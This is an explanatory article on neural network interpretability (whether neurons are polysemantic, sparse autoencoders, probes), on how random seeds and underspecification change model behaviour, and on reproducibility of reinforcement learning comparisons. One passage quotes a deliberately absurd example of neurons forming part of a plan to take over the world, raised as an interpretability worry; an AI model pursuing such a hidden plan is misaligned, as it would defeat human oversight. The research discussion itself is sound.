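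In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used the method on a very small language model with 512 neurons and found features that looked far clearer than its neurons, including one that seemed to represent God. Results on larger models were disappointing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), different teams got different features from the same model, and the features were vaguer than their labels. A "God" feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. On practical tasks such as lie detection, sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods.

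A linear probe is a simpler method. In the version that Astral Codex Ten describes, a researcher averages a model's activations on texts about cats. The average defines a direction, and activations further along it suggest that a new text is about cats. A probe needs labelled examples and finds only what the researcher looks for, so it cannot replace a method for discovering unknown features. But when the researcher already knows what to look for, an autoencoder is worth the extra work only if it is more accurate.

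In 2025, Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders that Adebayo and colleagues had run on saliency maps. They trained the autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the features scored about as interpretable on an automated rating as those from trained models. This is probably because random weights still pass on information about which words are in the text, so a feature can respond neatly to one word even in a model that has learned nothing. A clear label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it.

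Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after the autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Later that year the team described an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a concrete problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps, without expecting to reverse-engineer the whole model.

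### A second look at the neuron

Cammarata long accepted superposition and helped persuade others of it, but he has since changed his mind. His informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argues that the field misread its main evidence and that neurons are mostly legible as they are. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

He looked again at the images that activate 4e:55 for a single feature they might share, and saw a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron.

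The V shape would be unconvincing if it covered only cats and cars, because almost any two objects have something in common if one looks hard enough. The pool table and the round shapes make it more credible, because the V-shape description fits them and "cats and cars" does not. But on 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This weaker claim allows that the neuron might respond more to a cat's face than to an equally pointed piece of cardboard. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's count of more than a hundred such neurons in InceptionV1, each responding to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

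*Zoom In* had also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, as if to store "car" there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses this combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that stores a feature this way and then recovers it. Superposition is useful only if the network later recovers the features, as the triangle network does, so this removes an important example, though it isn't evidence that other networks lack such circuits.

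Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data the same but changing the architecture using later techniques for helping deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% were in the retrained version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest version covered broader categories, such as a single car neuron where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks use superposition because they have too few neurons, the smallest version should instead have been the hardest to interpret.

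I would expect a different result under superposition, so this seems to be the best evidence in the essay.

The retraining shows that a network of this size can work without polysemantic neurons. It is weaker evidence about why the original network had them, because the retrained network is a different one. The 99–100% figure also depends on what the person judging counts as easy.

For the neurons that still look polysemantic, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron comes to detect things close to what it already detects, and then things close to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". When he retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, they too had extended to related things. The idea goes back to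 a subsection of Goh, Cammarata and colleagues' *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021).

The "iy" neuron is still polysemantic by the 2020 definition, since "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the connection. But on this account there is a connection to find, whereas in superposition there may not be one. thezvi quotes another example from the essay, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to web addresses containing Base64, an encoding that turns data into apparently random characters. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words.

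### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted number concerns language models. Most of these are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. For each token the model keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. The neurons sit in a part of each layer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). In many current models, a neuron's activation is

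a = SiLU(g) · u

where g and u are two weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth variant of ReLU. The neuron then adds a·w to the stream, where w is a fixed list of weights belonging to that neuron.

If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts what it would otherwise have added. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata calls these the neuron's poles.

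In a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Counting poles is more generous than counting neurons, because a neuron that signals one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one main job in only about 81% of neurons. Later layers can respond differently to positive and negative activations, so counting poles is reasonable, but older studies used a different unit.

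In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. That figure is not directly comparable with the 90% found three years later, as thezvi points out. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and used a stricter test. A language model wrote a description of each neuron, and the project scored the description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron that responds mainly to boats, but also weakly to many other things, could fail that test and still count as having one main job.

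Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern tools and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about ±4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference from 1.7%. But the tools and the criterion both changed, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Goh and colleagues had already reported a similarly high figure, judging 76% of 50 sampled neurons interpretable in the last convolutional layer of CLIP, a network trained on images and text.

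Cammarata acknowledges that his figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next, while the tool used to interpret it looked only at the preceding text. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but early reviewers wanted a rough number.

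According to IBTimes UK, Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. thezvi quotes an example that people might classify differently, a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. One person could call this a single, very specific concept, and another could call it a combination of bargains, product comparisons and moral satisfaction. Without a rule for deciding, two careful people could audit the same neurons and report quite different percentages with a single meaning.

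### Testing the descriptions

A better approach is to ask what a description of a neuron lets somebody predict. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It is the technical companion to the essay, which Goodfire published in November, and it studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the MLP consists of many small groups of neurons called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token.

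They began by setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero at each step, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss was originally 2, for example, this rise would lower the (geometric) average probability the model gives the correct next token from about 13.5% to about 12.8%. Most activations therefore matter little for ordinary prediction, and researchers can concentrate on the strong ones, though this does not show that anyone can understand them. An average over ordinary text could also hide a large effect on a rare but important kind of input.

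Next, research agents (AI systems that run experiments) wrote a description of each neuron. A separate model used only the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. A vague description can score well on this test. The paper discusses a neuron for Colorado, and "American places" would probably distinguish its passages from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. Rare behaviour also hardly affects the score. If the neuron fires in half of the passages, and 1% of those involve a meaning that the description omits, missing every one of them lowers the score by half a percentage point.

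The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damaged the network's predictions, and then put in activations that a model had guessed token by token from the description. In the range where the neuron is highly active, this reversed 73% of the damage that they considered restorable. To do this, a description has to predict when and how strongly the neuron fires in the cases that matter to the rest of the network. "American places" would probably do badly, because it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires for Utah. But the test replaces one neuron at a time. If all of them were replaced, errors could accumulate through the layers, and the single-neuron result gives little indication of how fast.

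They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to do by memorising examples, so it suggests the agents had understood what activates the neurons most strongly. It doesn't test whether they had found everything else that activates them.

The paper's conclusion is more cautious than the essay's title. Most neurons have one computational role, or one that matters far more than their others, and the remaining neurons usually have a few. Tigges and colleagues say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

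Support from outside Goodfire came two weeks later, from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic if one considers only what makes it fire.

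A neuron always adds a multiple of the same list w, so if two unrelated concepts shared that list, the neuron would push both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one fact wrong, so removing a fact may be hard. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, which is encouraging for reading facts.

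### The neurons and the residual stream

If the neurons are mostly clean, superposition may exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like it occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a model with spare capacity.

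In GPT-2 XL, the stream is under more pressure because all 307,200 neurons read from and write to only 1,600 numbers per token. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to each other in that space, so the neurons' outputs must overlap. The triangle network is a closer model of this stream than of the neurons, because it stores features by addition and applies ReLU only when it reads them.

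Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She adds that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the method finds all the components, this result is consistent with the neurons not holding extra features.

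Experiments on small networks leave the question open. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that networks can perform at least some kinds of computation in superposition. A later small model also appeared to do this, computing 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

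If Linsefors is right, people could identify each neuron's job and still struggle to explain why it fired on a particular occasion. Its input is a weighted sum over a stream to which thousands of earlier neurons may each have contributed a little. This is one reason some researchers train language models with sparse weights, so that each neuron has few connections to trace.

Some concepts may not belong to any single neuron either. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes models in which days of the week and months of the year lie on loops, and historical years lie on a smooth curve. A position on a loop requires at least two numbers, so Tuesday could be a combination of activations in neurons that each respond to several days. Researchers could describe each of those neurons correctly, but that would be an indirect way to discover the loop.

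### How much remains to explain

Even a perfect dictionary of neurons might be too large to use. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an unreviewed study of 23 open models, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token. It kept the strongest activations and removed as many of the others as possible without raising the loss by more than the 2.9% in Goodfire's paper. In all four families of dense models, which run all their neurons for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

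| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from the 2.9% limit itself, because larger models usually have a lower loss and are therefore allowed a smaller absolute rise. The study also measures how many neurons are needed, not whether anyone can read them, so it does not justify its title on its own. Explaining one answer may not require all 286,000 neurons, since many could handle routine things such as grammar. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that neuron circuits can be both small and faithful to the model.

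The study raises two more specific doubts about the companion paper. Goodfire's count of removed activations left out one expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the reported 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12%.

The other doubt is that neurons in an expert can look selective because the router sends them only certain kinds of token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It did not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study of the 90% claim.

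Other critics doubt that readable neurons would solve the main problem. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes several reactions to the October essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. He estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

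Potts was responding to the essay before the companion paper appeared, and "hunch" is too dismissive for the tests in that paper. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two measure different things. Even in the small network at the start, predicting the output requires knowing how it combines the hidden units as well as what each one detects. A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and somebody could label nearly all of them while understanding very little of how they produce an answer. The summary does not explain how Hilton arrived at 0.01%, so the number is best read as "almost nothing".

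Cammarata is more hopeful about this. In passages that thezvi quotes, he argues that explanations constrain each other, like answers in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part one cares about. He calls the strongest version of this claim highly speculative. According to Newsroom America, he also accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

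Nanda worries most about those combinations. Hindustan Times reports his concern that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The difficulty is real because even 1,000 neurons form almost 500,000 pairs.

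How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who finds a neuron that responds to the metal token on a chest X-ray can switch the neuron off and see whether the diagnosis changes. This requires only a roughly correct description of that one neuron. To show that a classifier uses no such shortcut, the developer would have to rule out every neuron, and every combination of neurons, that could carry the same information. There could be a great many of these, because the hospital was recognisable from most regions of an X-ray.

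## Identical training runs that differ only in the random seed

The two small networks described earlier agreed on all four labelled examples but gave different answers when both inputs were 0.5. We wrote both by hand, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such pairs. Researchers can check whether it does by training a network many times on the same data with the same hyperparameters, changing only the random seed. If the runs score the same on the ordinary test set but behave differently on other data, a developer cannot tell from that test which behaviour a given run has.

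### Fifty copies of an image classifier

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first released in 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in the random seed, using models for image recognition, medical imaging, language, health records and genomics. In one experiment they trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fifty networks performed almost equally well on ImageNet's ordinary test images.

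They then ran stress tests, which measure a model under conditions that matter in use but that the ordinary test leaves out. The test photographs were the same, but software had pixelated or blurred them, or changed their contrast or brightness. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that on some of the tests, accuracy varied between seeds by orders of magnitude more than on the clean images. A network that did well on one kind of corruption did not necessarily do well on another.

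This comparison is relative, and the spread on clean images was tiny. If that spread were a tenth of a percentage point, one ten times as large would still be only one point. The result shows that the ordinary test is a poor guide to performance on corrupted images, but some differences between seeds may still be too small to matter.

The pattern also appeared in larger networks that had first learned from 300 million images. For these networks, the researchers varied the seed only during fine-tuning, the last stage, in which a network continues training on a particular task.

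Two medical tests are closer to practical use. In the first, networks looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the stress test used images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy on these images varied more between seeds than the ordinary test would have suggested. In the second, networks that recognised skin conditions varied between seeds in their accuracy for particular skin types, although their overall accuracy was stable. This result is harder to interpret because scores for small groups are noisier and laypeople had estimated the skin types from photographs, possibly with errors.

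The retina result complicates the advice from the chest X-ray case to test a network at more hospitals. If a hospital tests a network on its own camera and later installs a version retrained with a new seed, the earlier test is weaker evidence about the new version than it seems, even if both versions score the same on the developer's test set.

### What the data leave undecided

D'Amour and colleagues call the full procedure for training and validating a model a pipeline. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. Predictors count as distinct only if they compute different functions, since rescaling a hidden unit changes the weights but not the output. A similar idea is the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best model's.

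We can see how equal scores hide different behaviour by looking at where two networks disagree. Suppose networks f and g disagree only on a set of inputs D. Let P be the source of the training and test data and Q a new source, and write P(D) and Q(D) for the share of inputs from each that fall in D. Then

|error of f on P − error of g on P| ≤ P(D)
|error of f on Q − error of g on Q| ≤ Q(D)

If D makes up 0.1% of the old source and 30% of the new one, the two error rates can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points on the old source but by up to 30 percentage points on the new one.

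More data from the old source may not help. A million more examples with inputs of exactly 0 or 1 would not distinguish the two small networks, but a single labelled example with both inputs at 0.5 would. If D is rare but not absent, more data can help slowly, since a million examples would include about a thousand from D. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the error on P but no information about Q(D).

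D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where people use the model. The hospital shortcut was largely a mismatch, because a network that ignored the hospital would have had a higher loss on the training data. With underspecification, a network without the fault can score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. In principle, a developer can therefore fix underspecification without losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

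### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on text, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on examples like those in the training data.

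McCoy and colleagues then used a stress test called HANS to check for simple rules that a model might learn instead of syntax. One such rule is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The rule often works, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on sentences where this rule gives the wrong answer.

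| Sentence type | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every run scored at least 93% on sentences for which the rule gives the right answer, so the better runs had learned something about word order and did not do well here just by answering "does not follow" more often. They had not learned much, since the average over these five types was only 28% and guessing would give 50%.

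On passive sentences, by contrast, almost every run made the same mistake, predicting from "The student was stopped by the doctor" that the student stopped the doctor. These results varied less between seeds than any others in the table, so they would look the most reliable if variation were the only measure.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many equally attractive minima, so the starting weights and the order of the examples decide which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. They found that the runs that used syntax and the runs that relied on the simple rule lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions where one can move from one network's weights to another's without passing through much worse networks.

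### How much is luck

Some of the variation in test scores between seeds is only noise from the test set. Two networks can be equally good overall but make mistakes on different examples, so one will score higher on any particular test set by chance. If they disagree on a share d of n test examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of up to about √(d/n) from chance alone.

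In McCoy's experiment, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 6.9% of the 9,815 ordinary test examples. At that rate, chance gives the difference in accuracy between two runs a standard deviation of about 0.27 percentage points, or 0.19 for each run's accuracy. Among 100 runs, the best and worst would then differ by about 0.9 points even if all were equally good. The actual difference was 1.2 points, so most of it could be luck. Luck cannot explain most of the 66-point range on the swapped sentences. Even with only 1,000 sentences, and runs that disagreed on every one, it would produce a range of about 11 points.

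*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs for each of two versions of BERT, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller version, the standard deviation between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but the paper estimates only 0.21 on unlimited data from the same source. Choosing the runs in the top 15% on one set of examples improved the average score on another by just 0.09 points. For the larger version, the standard deviation was 2.24 on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on unlimited data, so nearly all of the variation would remain with more test data.

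Small differences in an ordinary test score between seeds are therefore often harmless, but the case for ignoring seed variation is weaker for individual examples. Two of McCoy's runs with different seeds and almost the same accuracy give different answers to about one in fourteen ordinary examples.

### Larger language models

BERT is small and old by current standards. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely consistent across seeds, even though the models had been trained to predict text rather than to answer such questions. This is evidence that seeds do not matter everywhere.

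The individual answers were less consistent. van der Wal and colleagues measure agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models ended training at about 0.5. With four options and chance agreement of 25%, two runs therefore chose the same answer about 62% of the time. McCoy's runs would score roughly 0.9 on their ordinary test. But they all started from the same pretrained BERT and had an easier task, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from training from scratch.

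Two of the ten runs at the largest size were clear exceptions, with sudden spikes in the loss and lower final accuracy. Their weight statistics departed from the usual pattern long before accuracy fell. However, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably, so a developer who used this method to abandon a bad run would already have completed most of it.

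Some differences shrink as models get larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that different runs give to the next token. The runs first became more alike and then diverged sharply. Runs of larger models slowly converged again, faster with increasing size, while runs of the smaller ones never did. The runs agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. An average over ordinary text could therefore look stable while the runs still differed on names or technical terms.

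*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports results at two larger sizes. Its models were trained on random selections from two collections of web text, with three seeds for each.

| Text collection | Standard deviation, 1.34 billion parameters | Standard deviation, 3.33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.56 points | 0.03 points |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.41 points | 0.09 points |

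Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could be from about half to six times the measured one. This uncertainty could easily explain the drop for FineWeb-Edu, but not the larger drop for DCLM. Varying a different seed, which decided which FineWeb-Edu documents went into the training set, produced no such drop. The standard deviation was 0.26 points in the smaller model and 0.45 in the larger.

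Variation between seeds also depends on the measure. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with eight seeds and found large differences on many benchmarks, even when only the starting weights changed. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed fairly stable, as did scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a 3-billion-parameter model on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text helps. Without the brackets, average scores varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds, but scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, varied by 1.6 points. The measured effect of the brackets on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a team with only one seed could have concluded either that the brackets harmed grammar or that they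 helped.

Some abilities are close to all or nothing. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the models split into those that could do this and those that mostly could not. If researchers train only one model at each size, the ability may therefore seem to improve smoothly or appear suddenly, depending on the seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such jumps to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to use for a task. It also cites evidence that larger models are more likely to succeed, but a failed run is still much worse than a successful one.

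These studies suggest that average scores become more stable with scale. But their largest models have about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the studies are weak evidence about rare skills or stress-test results in models hundreds of times larger.

### What the remedies cost

D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers begin by specifying stress tests for any model meant for real use. These tests usually require new labelled data, such as doctor-graded retinal photographs from another camera, and somebody who knows what is likely to change. Developers have to keep revising the tests because both the requirements and the world change.

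A stress test can also help to choose between runs, but only for the behavior it measures. Picking the best of McCoy's 100 runs on swapped sentences would raise accuracy on them from 19% to 66%, but this requires fine-tuning 100 times instead of once, and the chosen run would still get nearly all passives wrong. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* warns that, without further assumptions, accuracy on the original source cannot be used to choose the model that will do best elsewhere.

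Reporting results from several seeds gives a fairer picture of a training method. The mean of k runs has a standard error of σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. For the swapped sentences, σ is 17 percentage points, so the standard error is about 10 points with three runs and about 5 with ten. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that few researchers compare several seeds of large fine-tuned models, because doing so is expensive.

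Extra runs may be worthwhile when the effect under study is small. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning project, the researchers admit that they had been comparing training recipes as if repeating a recipe would give exactly the same score. When they did repeat a recipe, the variation between runs was about twice the error bar usually quoted, which covers only the choice of test questions. Researchers can sometimes reduce the noise by using the same seeds for both methods and comparing them seed by seed. In the bracket study, the average score varied by 0.5 points between seeds, but the seed-by-seed gains from the brackets were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

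Training with several seeds helps a researcher judge a method, but a hospital still installs one network. Averaging the predictions of several runs makes the installed system depend less on any one seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that averaging language models this way lowers the loss, and that varying only the starting weights or only the data order gives most of the benefit. The main drawback is that every answer requires running all the networks.

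Taking a majority vote doesn't help when most runs make the same mistake. For the vote to be right about a swapped sentence, at least half of McCoy's runs must be right about it. Since the average run is right 19% of the time, the vote can be right about at most 38% of the sentences, compared with 66% for the best single run. The vote would be more stable than one run, but it would still get most of the swapped sentences wrong.

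Adding constraints addresses the cause more directly by making training favour some solutions over others. McCoy and colleagues propose models with stronger built-in biases, or training sets that cover more kinds of sentence. Adding correctly labelled passives would at least penalise the rule that fails on them, but someone has to think of passives and label them. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* avoids having to name the missing cases by training several models that must rely on independent features. These models find useful cues that ordinary training mostly misses, and the number of such models measures how underspecified the task is. Combining the right set of features improved accuracy on data from other sources. But the training data cannot show which set is right, so developers still need some data from the new setting or knowledge of how it differs.

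## Reinforcement learning results that depend on settings and on the starting model

When researchers compare two training methods, the runs usually differ in choices such as learning rate, network size and code, as well as in the random seed. These choices can determine which method performs better. Reinforcement learning provided an early and well-documented example.

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. The network, or policy, receives a description of a situation and picks an action. The environment, such as a simulated robot, then returns a new situation and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the weights so that actions followed by a high total reward (the return) become more likely. A person still has to write the rule that calculates the reward, but doesn't have to supply the correct actions. Because the policy generates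 its own training data, a small difference early in training can grow into a large one. For example, if a robot always falls over in the first second, the policy has only falls to learn from.

### Four algorithms and a hopping robot

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested four algorithms often used as baselines: TRPO, PPO, ACKTR and DDPG. The algorithms controlled simulated robots, such as the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. The researchers changed one setting at a time and ran each setting with five random seeds. The table shows the average return on Hopper for two sizes of policy network.

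| Algorithm | Hidden layers of 64 and 64 units | Hidden layers of 400 and 300 units |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,828 | 2,909 |
| PPO | 2,790 | 61 |
| DDPG | 1,632 | 1,419 |
| ACKTR | 1,608 | 2,577 |

PPO beat ACKTR by more than 1,000 points with the small network, but hardly learned anything with the large one and lost by about 2,500. Both sizes were common in the literature, so two careful teams could have published opposite rankings.

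Henderson and colleagues found that each update changed the large network's behaviour about 34 times as much as the small one's. They suggest that PPO may have needed a different learning rate or a different limit on update size, so the failure does not show that PPO cannot use a large network.

Results also depended on the code. Three published versions of TRPO, run with the same hyperparameters on HalfCheetah, had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. The scale of the reward also affected results. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 changes the size of the numbers in the training calculation but not which policy is best. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01, and the effect of rescaling differed between robots.

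The algorithm that scored highest could also depend on the robot. DDPG had the highest average on HalfCheetah (5,037, against 3,043 for PPO) and the lowest on Hopper. On a third robot, Swimmer, a high score didn't always mean that the robot had learned to swim. It can get about 130 points by curling up and flailing, which is more than PPO's average of 107. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend showing the robot's behaviour as well as its score.

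In their best-known experiment, Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm, TRPO, on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016. There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided division would turn up about once in 126 random draws. So the experiment is better evidence that such a false difference can occur than of how often it does. But five runs were a lot at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own.

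Some papers also reported only the best of several runs. If returns follow a normal distribution, averaging the best five of ten runs gives a result about 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean, with no improvement in the method.

These results are old, and the particular scores are of little help in judging current systems. But PPO is still used, and the problem of unequal settings also affects fields where training is more stable.

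### Untuned baselines

Researchers usually give their new method more attention than the old method they compare it with. If they tune the new one for weeks but copy the old one's settings from an earlier paper, the comparison measures the tuning as well as the method.

Melis and colleagues (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, showed how much tuning could matter. They used automatic search to tune several language models, including the LSTM, a design from before the transformer that processes text one token at a time. Newer designs had apparently overtaken the LSTM, but after tuning, and with suitable regularisation (measures against overfitting), the standard LSTM beat them. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached a similar result with a plain LSTM.

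The same problem appeared in more recent work on optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's usual size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate whatever the scale of its gradient. Papers have often claimed that newer optimizers reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

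In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these optimizers against a carefully tuned AdamW. They first found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. An optimizer that looks twice as fast as that recipe could therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

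Giving both optimizers the same settings does not make the comparison fair either. For example, the best value for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer, so a shared value would handicap at least one.

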